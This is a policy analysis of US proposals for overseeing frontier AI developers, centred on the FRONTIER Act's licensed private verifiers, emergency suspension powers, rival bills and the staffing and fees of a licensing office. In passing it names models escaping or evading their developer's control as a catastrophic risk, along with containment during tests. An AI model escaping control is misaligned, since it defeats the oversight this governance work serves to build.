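| Tier | Revenue and AI development spending over 36 months | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | None, but it must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
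| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | A yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | The yearly audit, and continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes a co-sponsor, Scott Franklin, as saying the bill targeted only a "handful of companies". A company must meet both conditions to enter a tier, so an independent laboratory that raised $20 billion, trained a very powerful model and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier and need no outside check. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if small models keep catching up with large ones, as OpenAI's o1-mini did in 2024, only Congress could bring their developers under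 the law.

The yearly audit checks whether a company did what it promised, while a licensed verifier also judges whether the promises are good enough. Tern, the careless firm in the invented example, might pass a yearly audit by promising little, although Commerce would set minimum requirements for every framework.

Verifiers would apply a standard called "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which a model meets if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must also help with a weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control.

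A verifier would therefore have to estimate both the chance of a disaster and how much good the model will do. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that regulators can estimate the chance of a disaster for AI. The standard would also let a developer argue that a very useful model should be allowed to carry a risk that would disqualify a less useful one.

### How a verifier would get a licence

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would keep them up to date, how it would check that developers corrected weaknesses, and who would do the work. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is "adequate to ensure" that the models it assesses meet the standard.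 Expert panels could advise on particular risks.

The FRONTIER Act leaves most conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers to the Under Secretary. Those rules must require verifiers to disclose their funding and check their staff and leaders for conflicts. For the simpler yearly audit, the bill bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other and bans payment that depends on the result, but it does not repeat these bans for verifiers. Each developer would choose its verifier and presumably pay it, much as the factories in Gujarat paid the auditors who reported false readings.

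The Under Secretary could order another assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. Repeat checks were part of the reform that worked in Gujarat. However, the bill sets no minimum number of them and does not require a different verifier to do them.

A verifier would lose its licence if its plan was misleading, or if it seriously departed from that plan, lost its independence, or let its methods become obsolete. It would also lose the licence if a model it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This last rule gives verifiers a good reason to be strict, but it depends on someone discovering that the model falls short, which might happen only after a disaster.

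Verifiers would be almost immune from lawsuits over catastrophes. Injured people could sue only for wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence, and people who lost only property could not sue at all. A French court held TÜV Rheinland negligent over the PIP implants, but negligence would not be enough under this bill. Some immunity is probably necessary, because a small organisation could hardly insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster. However, losing the licence would then be the main penalty for careless work, since the bill's fines for breaking the verification rules apply only to developers.

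### After a bad report

If Harrow, the careful firm with the dangerous chemistry model, were large enough to need a verifier, it would have to give the verifier prompt access to staff, systems and unredacted records. Harrow could impose reasonable security rules, and the verifier would have to disclose any serious limits on what it saw. "Systems" presumably includes models, but the bill does not mention the safeguard-free versions that AISI considers necessary for good testing.

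At least every six months, the verifier would send its report to Harrow and Commerce at the same time, so Harrow could not press for changes before officials saw it. Harrow would have 14 days to describe how it would correct any weaknesses, and the verifier would have seven more to judge whether those corrections were enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, Harrow would have to send Commerce its response and the verifier's opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the report. If the verifier later concluded that a favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to tell Commerce.

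Harrow might reply that it will fix its safeguards next year, and the verifier might answer that this is too late. The bill does not clearly require Harrow to act sooner. Harrow could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to file a response, but the bill sets no fine for rejecting the verifier's advice. The licensing rules are supposed to cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might let the Under Secretary fill this gap.

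Fathom (2026), the non-profit that promotes this system of licensed verifiers, supports the July bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Under the bill, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The June draft went further, allowing a state or federal attorney general to ask a court to block a product that a verifier found too dangerous to release. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins who helped develop the system, described that draft in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026).

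### The secretary's emergency powers

The secretary could then suspend or restrict the training, release or internal use of a model. A provisional order would need only a preliminary finding and would last up to 45 days. A final order would need written reasons and would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. A company that disobeyed an order could be fined $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

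The word "imminent" may restrict the secretary less than it seems. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. On a literal reading, Harrow's chemistry model already presents an imminent catastrophic risk, even if nobody is about to misuse it. A company would surely argue for a narrower reading, and a court would have to decide which one applies.

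These powers would replace improvised actions like the one Commerce took in June 2026. Other officials, including the president, could restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure. An administration might still try to use export controls by citing another reason, such as ordinary espionage.

A provisional order would have been much better than the private letter used to impose controls on Anthropic. The controls lasted 18 days, so a single order could have covered them. Commerce would have had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why it could not wait. Congress would have received a copy within three days. The department would also have had to show the company its evidence at a hearing and publish its reasons for lifting the order.

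Some of the weaknesses seen in June would remain. Commerce could issue an order without first publishing a provisional version or carrying out a technical assessment, and courts could review it only if the company raised a constitutional claim. The secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could ignore the advice. A well-founded test result might therefore have no more effect than CAISI's seems to have had.

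### Trahan's revisions

The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). After the attack on Hugging Face, one of the Democrats, Suhas Subramanyam, pressed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models during tests (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised version of the bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would keep state laws that protect people better than the federal one and override weaker laws, but the text was still unavailable a week later. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision would also widen incident reporting. Developers would have to disclose their use of AI systems to build new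 models with little human involvement, and submit to audits of that use. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

The most important open question about the auditors is who would choose them. If the government assigned a verifier to each company, it would remove the auditors' main reason to be lenient. Neither Broadband Breakfast nor Lau and colleagues report such a change. A second Broadband Breakfast article, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), describes the Act as embedding outside evaluators in AI laboratories, which the July text does not do. It also lists who would license the auditors and who would pay them as questions for the next Congress.

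The new Congress begins in January, and bills that have not passed by then will lapse. Democrats will control both chambers, but Trump can veto what they pass, so Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Ted Lieu, who will be the fourth-ranking House Democrat, is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. His separate AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Congress would have to reconcile that power with the FRONTIER Act, which reserves such orders for the secretary of commerce.

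### The states

The June draft would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that more than 200 state legislators signed a letter against the draft. The July bill covers fewer subjects but has no end date. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning disclosure, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risks.

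The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws this clause targets. Hadfield describes all three as transparency laws, under which developers publish a safety framework and disclose how they handle catastrophic risks. She thinks this still leaves developers to judge their own work.

California legislators have also considered rules for auditors. The 2025 version of AB 1405 required auditors of AI systems to enrol with a state agency from 2027. Enrolment would identify the auditors to the state but would not assess their competence. SB 813, as introduced the same year, let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification was voluntary and gave developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries and damage.

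Neither of these versions required developers to be audited, so the July bill might well have allowed both. That bill would stop states from requiring catastrophic-risk audits. Trahan's revision would let a state require them if its rule was stricter than the federal one, but someone would have to decide which rule was stricter. That could be difficult if, for example, a state required more frequent audits but allowed less qualified auditors.

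### The case for private verifiers

Hadfield argues that the government should not simply pay CAISI to test the models because "the tests don't exist yet". She thinks a legal duty to hire verifiers would draw money and talent into the science of measurement. At present, small organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce do the best independent work with whatever access they can negotiate.

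Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the idea before the bill, in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would decide what outcomes it wanted and require companies to buy regulatory services from private regulators it had licensed. The regulators would compete to find better methods. Dean Ball, who also wrote the proposal to regulate AI companies as organisations, suggested a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers that sought certification would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

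Private bodies can also pay more than a government and hire faster, which matters because a test can become too easy within months. Fathom adds that the FRONTIER Act would not write one testing method into law. This is an advantage over a detailed certification standard, which might be outdated before officials finished writing it.

Competition among verifiers improves their methods only if developers want better ones. A developer wants a verifier that works quickly and discreetly and ends up satisfied. It might pay extra for one that finds flaws its own staff miss, and companies do publicly credit AISI for such findings. But AISI cannot make them lose a sale. A verifier's bad report goes directly to the government, so a company would have some reason to prefer a less thorough verifier.

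### Few auditors and few clients

If six companies were large enough to need a verifier and three verifiers had licences, each verifier would have two clients on average, and losing one would halve its income. A verifier would have to prove its independence from the AI industry to get a licence, but almost all its income would then come from that industry's fees. The bill's sponsors seem aware of this danger, because the bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number of verifiers and threats to their independence.

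Having so few verifiers would also make it hard to punish a bad one. If one of three lost its licence, its clients would need a replacement at once, and the other two might lack the staff to take them on. An Under Secretary could easily decide to keep a mediocre verifier rather than leave its clients without one.

Hadfield's best argument also creates a problem for the licensing office. If reliable tests do not exist, no applicant can have a plan adequate to ensure safety. An Under Secretary who read the law strictly would have to refuse everyone. The duty to hire a verifier would then never begin, because it starts a year after the first suitable verifier gets its licence. Under a looser reading, the Under Secretary would license promising applicants and hope that their methods improved.

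The looser reading seems more sensible, but it requires someone who can tell a promising method from a worthless one. The Under Secretary would need the same judgement to revoke licences for obsolete methods, as the bill requires. An office without its own testers could check an applicant's funding and staff qualifications, but would have to rely on the expert panels for the rest. The field is small, so some panel members would probably know the applicants well.

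Miranda Bogen, who once led responsible-AI strategy at Meta and now runs a research group at the Center for Democracy & Technology, has raised a different objection, that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". A paper she co-wrote in September also warns of capture, and of rules that protect established companies from new competitors. Her objection about outside testers applies directly to the July bill, under which a verifier can recommend a correction but only the secretary can stop a model.

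### What outside auditors can do now

In a six-day investigation at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research corrected the company's own account of the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI's limits on the investigation's scope left the missed warning in May unexplained. A verifier with the access promised in the FRONTIER Act could have asked for the records from May, and OpenAI would have risked a daily fine for refusing to provide them.

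*Frontier AI Auditing*, the 2026 proposal from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), sets out four levels of assurance that can describe such differences in depth. The lowest is an audit of a system over a limited period, and the highest is continuous checking that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. The work at OpenAI was much closer to the bottom of this scale. A law that specified a level would stop companies from presenting a short visit as a full audit. Under the July bill, the verifier would propose its own methods, within minimum requirements set by the Under Secretary.

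In September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. OpenAI's November pilot is evidence that it has partly kept its promise, although it can still withhold material from the four outside groups taking part.

The evidence on Anthropic is less specific. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei proposed a law that would give embedded evaluators "employee-like access". He said Anthropic had already taken many of the steps in his proposal, such as delaying the next model's initial training by at least six weeks. That delay does not show that any outside evaluator works inside the company.

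Embedded evaluators could learn things that a visitor would miss, such as whether staff ignore alerts. They might also grow fond of the staff they evaluate, as an inspector stationed at a nuclear site for years might. They would need an employer other than the developer and a right to report to the government without the developer's permission. Under a voluntary pledge, they would have these protections only if the developer agreed to them.

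### Which checks to keep public

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein et al., 2024) studies audits in nine other regimes and recommends dividing the work between public bodies and private auditors. Public bodies would take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings, because the risks are high and the information is sensitive. Private auditors under public supervision could examine a company's management and security, since other industries already have such audits, and run tests that need only an ordinary user's access.

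The FRONTIER Act would give nearly all these checks to private verifiers. A rival bill, the American AI Security Act, would have the government test models. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a powerful model before release. The agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to check it for dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before launching, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

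Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government. He is probably right about clearances, since testers who cannot see classified intelligence about weapons may not know which of a model's answers are dangerous. His argument about capacity is weaker, because the NSA would also have to find biologists.

Congress could combine the two bills, with government scientists testing models for the most serious dangers and private verifiers examining how each company is run. Government scientists with access to classified information would then test Harrow's chemistry model, and a verifier could ask Tern who was doing the missing safety chief's job. The two groups would have to share their findings, because a dangerous model is a greater risk if the company cannot secure it.

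## Designing and staffing a licensing office

Even if private auditors did most of the checking, a government office would have to license them, repeat some of their work and act when they reported problems. Congress has not decided which office should do this. It could enlarge CAISI, create a new office in the Department of Commerce, give the job to the National Security Agency (NSA) or the Department of Energy, or set up a separate agency.

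### Five possible homes

| Design | Expertise at the start | Power over developers | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged CAISI | A few dozen people, mostly engineers and scientists, who already test frontier models | None unless Congress grants it | Also has the job of helping American AI companies |
| Commerce office under a Senate-confirmed head | None, unless it absorbs CAISI | Could grant and refuse licences | Belongs to a department that promotes business |
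| NSA | Hacking and secret intelligence about threats | Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations | Might want to use the models it reviews |
| Department of Energy | Weapons scientists, large computers, secure laboratories | None over AI companies now | Builds AI data centres with technology companies |
| Standalone agency | None | Whatever Congress grants | No rival mission, but would recruit from the companies it reviews |

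CAISI is the best starting point for expertise in AI itself. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, describes it as the government's densest concentration of AI talent, with only 20 to 30 full-time staff. But the commerce secretary has told CAISI to defend American companies against unnecessary foreign regulation, and Mahmood wants it to help industry win the AI race. Officials who represent these companies abroad would find it awkward to refuse one of them a licence at home. Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission because of a similar conflict.

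The American AI Security Act would give the technical work to the NSA, but the Department of Commerce would write the regulations, according to MeriTalk. Developers would have to submit information about training, safety tests and release plans, and undergo another review after a substantial modification. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that the NSA would have full access to the models. The agency may have a conflict of interest because it hacks foreign targets itself, so a model that is exceptionally good at hacking would be useful to it as well as dangerous to Americans.

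The Department of Energy could probably fill the gap in biology and nuclear science. A June draft of the Great American AI Act would have had it work with two science agencies to set up a testbed where public and private laboratories could evaluate AI systems together (FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). But the department is building a large AI data centre, Solstice, with Nvidia and Oracle, so it has a stake in the industry's growth.

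A standalone agency would avoid these rival missions. Congress could give its leaders fixed terms, though Trump dismissed a nuclear commissioner in 2025 despite such a term. But a new agency would take the longest to build, since it would begin without staff, computers or secure offices.

All five designs lack people who inspect AI companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would copy the Federal Reserve, which keeps permanent supervision teams for the largest banks. Under ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, one government team would test each developer's models and another would examine its safety practices. ARI leaves open whether the teams would belong to one agency or several. A Commerce Department office that absorbed CAISI and borrowed specialists from the NSA and the Energy Department's laboratories could probably start soonest. It would still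 have to hire its inspectors from outside AI, perhaps from bank supervision.

### The FRONTIER Act's missing office

The FRONTIER Act, the House bill on private auditors, would give nearly all of the work to a new Under Secretary in the Department of Commerce. Within 180 days, this official would have to write the licensing rules for auditors, set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and define when a modified model needs a new report. The Under Secretary would also receive incident reports and the unredacted versions of companies' documents.

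The bill creates this post in one line of its definitions. It does not set up an office, authorise a budget or grant special hiring powers, and it allows only narrow fees. The June draft had proposed giving CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and the power to pay experts above the usual federal scale. The July bill does not mention CAISI.

Critics fairly say that the proposal barely creates an office, and its lack of special hiring powers is a more serious gap than its lack of an authorised budget. Congress would have to vote the money separately even if the proposal authorised a budget. Without hiring powers, however, the office would be limited to ordinary federal pay until another law changed it. The deadline makes this worse, because the Under Secretary would have to recruit staff and write complicated rules in the same six months.

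The Senate confirms the other under secretaries of commerce, but the secretary alone would appoint this one. Requiring confirmation would be a useful check on who gets the job, because senators could question a candidate in public about ties to AI companies. But it could also leave the post empty for months, and it would not stop a president from later dismissing the person over an unwelcome finding.

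### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* on 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed his executive order. The plan would make CAISI permanent and, once CAISI had enough expertise, require developers to submit the most capable models to it for evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a model. The developer would decide whether to release it and would publish CAISI's findings with its own response. Federal agencies would have to stop using frontier models that had not been through a recognised evaluation.

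OpenAI would benefit from this plan. No official could stop its launches, and a single federal law would override state laws on the same risks. The ban on government use of untested models would also favour companies that could afford the testing. But OpenAI was asking for a compulsory examination of its own products, which no American law then required.

Two weeks later, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published a commentary on each provision of OpenAI's blueprint under the same title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). Khan warns that Congress could cancel state laws on the day it passed a bill, but CAISI would need years to develop its tests, so there might be a period with neither state laws nor federal tests. OpenAI says Congress should override state law once the federal system is "in place", which would avoid the gap only if "in place" means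 that the system is working.

Khan also points out that CAISI would develop its methods with the companies it measures, including a way to measure how much AI is speeding up its own development. Companies that helped choose the measurements would influence what counted as dangerous. She accepts that CAISI needs their knowledge, but wants it to keep the final say, publish the methods and have outsiders validate them.

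### Anthropic's draft bill

A draft bill from Anthropic would let the government suspend a model, but only through a court. Politico reported in October 2026 that the company had been showing the bill to members of Congress, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarises it. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. No other federal body could suspend a model.

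Private evaluators would register with Commerce, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that the draft would override state and local rules on risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports.

Anthropic has a clear interest in its own draft. In June it had lost two models for 18 days because of one letter from the commerce secretary, and under the draft officials would apparently have had to persuade a judge first. A judge is more independent of the White House than CAISI is, but has no laboratory and would depend on evidence from Commerce and the company. The list of dangers is also narrow. As reported, it leaves out chemical weapons, so Commerce could not use this power against the model at Harrow, the careful firm in the invented example,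 however well the model explained nerve agents.

As a compromise, ARI suggests that an emergency order take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. The government could then act as quickly as it did in June, but would have to defend its evidence within days.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* says that overriding state laws contradicts the company's June position that states should keep their powers "absent a strong federal law". Anthropic could reply that its draft is such a law, but the draft seems weaker than the company's own June framework. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* quotes Anthropic's minimum as a federal law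 "at least as strong" as that framework. Khan describes the framework as a testing regime like the FAA's, under which officials could block or reverse releases that failed. Under the draft, they could do so only in cases of imminent catastrophe and with a judge's approval.

Anthropic's view has some influence in Congress. Newsquawk, a financial news service, relayed a Punchbowl report, based on unnamed sources, that disagreements with Anthropic held up a bill by Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar.

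### When the reviewer runs out of time

Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed a legal deadline, even if CAISI was late because it lacked staff or computers. The American AI Security Act has a similar rule, which would apply after the NSA's 30 days and any extension had passed.

Khan objects that "a mandate whose failure mode is automatic permission inverts the usual precautionary logic". The busier the office, the more models would reach the public without a complete review. Congress could also weaken the law without amending it, by cutting the office's budget.

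American drug law also used to approve applications by default if the FDA did not act within 60 days. The FDA's Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market only because each request for more evidence restarted the 60 days. OpenAI's blueprint does not restart the deadline in this way, so a developer could delay its answers until time ran out. Pausing the deadline while the developer owed an answer would remove the incentive to delay.

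If a missed deadline instead meant no release, an understaffed office could hold back a harmless model for months, and its officials would have less reason to hurry. Khan suggests a time-limited extension, which the American AI Security Act already has, but an extension only postpones the choice between the two defaults. A better rule might let the developer release the model to a small group of customers after the extension while the review continued, much as OpenAI first released GPT-5.6.

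Deadlines can also affect reviews that finish on time. Carpenter and his colleagues linked drug approvals made just before a deadline to later safety problems, and AI examiners would feel the same pressure to drop an unanswered question. If an office ran out of time, it should have to publish a list of unfinished tests so that nobody mistook the release for an approval.

### Hiring from the companies under review

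Under the 2025 pay tables, most federal salaries were capped at $195,200. Agencies can add bonuses of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with permission, but an ordinary employee's total pay cannot exceed the top of the executive scale, which was $250,600 in 2025. Mahmood puts the median pay of software engineers at AI companies above $500,000, so an engineer on median pay would lose about half of it or more by joining the government.

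Some existing exceptions to federal pay and hiring rules could help. The federal personnel office can approve "critical position pay" above the normal limit. The Pentagon can hire a limited number of "highly qualified experts" outside the usual rules, and Mahmood suggests letting agency heads or their chief AI officers hire up to 20 AI experts the same way. ARI mentions the special pay and hiring powers of a national laboratory. OpenAI prefers the powers Congress gave the CHIPS programme, which subsidises semiconductor factories, and says they would allow competitive pay, but Khan thinks they would only make hiring faster.

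The government can recruit technical staff without matching the companies' pay, as AISI has shown by hiring more than 100. The U.S. Tech Force, which offers federal technical fellowships of one or two years in cohorts of 1,000, received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. Many of those people were presumably not qualified to test frontier models, but the number suggests that pay is not the only thing that attracts applicants.

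Secondments can bring in rarer skills. Agencies can already borrow staff from universities, non-profit organisations and federally funded research centres, and share the cost with them. The Pentagon can also borrow staff from private companies. Mahmood proposes a reserve whose members would work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs. That could suit someone who builds testing software, but a person on an AI company's payroll should not help decide whether a rival gets a licence.

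Requiring security clearances reduces the pool of candidates further. Mahmood says that most employees of AI developers are foreign nationals, who generally cannot get an American clearance. Staff with clearances also need computers that can run a model alongside secret data. In 2025 the US military command for the Middle East obtained 28 advanced Nvidia chips for classified work, and its chief data officer boasted that he knew of nothing comparable on the Defense Department's classified networks, at a time when commercial data centres had tens of thousands of chips. Khan adds that agencies still have no workable way to share secret data with CAISI, and that sharing it may be harder than gathering it.

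An office that hires from AI companies must also keep recruits from reviewing their former employers. Suppose it has nine hacking specialists, three each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If they cannot review a former employer for two years, only six can test a model from any of those companies during that time, so the office needs about 50% more specialists to have nine for every test. New employees must also sell most of their shares in technology companies. This rule makes hiring harder, as Mahmood says, but an examiner who owned shares in an applicant could hardly be impartial.

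ARI proposes limiting staff movement between examiners and developers and rotating the examination teams. An examiner on a temporary "tour of duty", which OpenAI recommends, may be thinking about the next job from the first day. A longer appointment at higher pay would cost more but would probably give the examiner less reason to please a future employer.

### How many people the office would need

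No government appears to have published how many person-days a full frontier model test takes, so any staffing estimate rests on assumptions. AISI's published plans give durations of one to two weeks for a standard test and several weeks for the most thorough, but the team sizes here are guesses.

In the low case, five developers each release three major models a year, which makes 15 tests. Each test takes 15 people two working weeks, or 150 person-days, for a total of 2,250. Examining each company takes four people ten weeks a year, or 200 person-days, for a total of 1,000. If each examiner can do 200 days of this work a year, the office needs about 16 examiners. It would probably need as many people again to build tests, write standards, handle legal work and protect the computers, for a total staff of about 33.

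In the high case, ten developers release eight models each, 30 people spend four weeks testing each model, and eight people spend 20 weeks examining each developer. That comes to 56,000 person-days, which requires 280 examiners and a total staff of 560.

| Assumption | Low | High | Total staff if only this one is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 5 | 10 | 65 |
| Major releases per developer each year | 3 | 8 | 70 |
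| Person-days per model test | 150 | 600 | 100 |
| Person-days per yearly company review | 200 | 800 | About 63 |
| **Total staff** | **About 33** | **560** | |

The length of a model test affects the staffing estimate most. Lengthening the test alone triples the staff in the low case, and shortening it alone cuts the high case from 560 to 200. The true figure may well be towards the upper end, since AISI has warned that cheaper tests can understate what a model can do. OpenAI suggests using AI in technical assessments, which could save a lot of time, but examiners would then have to decide how far to trust a model that an applicant might have built.

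Reviewing companies takes far fewer people than testing models. An office that issued only developer licences would need about 10 staff in the low case and 80 in the high case. But it would have to rely on model tests run by others, and it would still need staff who could judge the quality of those tests.

Yearly averages also hide busy periods. The low-case office has enough examiners for one test at a time, so it could finish two in succession within a 30-day deadline. If three companies submitted models in the same week, the third review would be late, and under OpenAI's plan that company could release its model without a completed review. An office has to hire enough examiners for its busiest month, or the law has to let it make companies wait longer.

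### Paying for it

If each employee costs $300,000 a year in pay, benefits and office space, the low-case office would cost about $10 million a year, roughly what Congress gives CAISI now. The high-case office would cost $168 million. The $100 million a year once proposed for CAISI would pay for about 330 people, or 250 if a quarter went to computing. Khan expects scarce staff and secure computers to cost more than running the tests, although AISI's experience suggests that thorough tests can be expensive too.

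Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. At that rate, they would spend $100 million in about 73 minutes. The industry could therefore pay for its own supervision, and it can outbid the government for almost any engineer it wants to keep. This does not mean that $100 million is too little to examine ten developers, because much of the companies' spending goes on data centres for ordinary business.

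Fees are the obvious way to fund the office. If five developers split $100 million equally, each would pay $20 million. That is about 0.6% of the yearly spending that would put a company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier, but 20% of the $100 million in yearly training costs at which ARI's rules would begin to apply. Fees proportional to spending would be fairer to smaller companies.

A yearly charge would also be better than a fee for each test, because it would give the office a steady income even if a company delayed a release for safety reasons. This matters because so few companies would pay. If one of five equal payers stopped building frontier models, the office would lose a fifth of its revenue until Congress or the regulator reset the charge. Congress should set the total itself so that officials do not have to bargain over budgets and deadlines with the companies they examine, as FDA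 officials do.

ARI proposes that developers pay for private audits through a fund that the regulator controls, with a cap on the share of an auditor's income that could come from any one developer. The same fund could pay for the government's own examiners, but it would not raise the limits on their salaries. In 2025 the FDA had both unspent fees and unfilled reviewer posts, so a law that funds an AI office through fees should also give it hiring powers.
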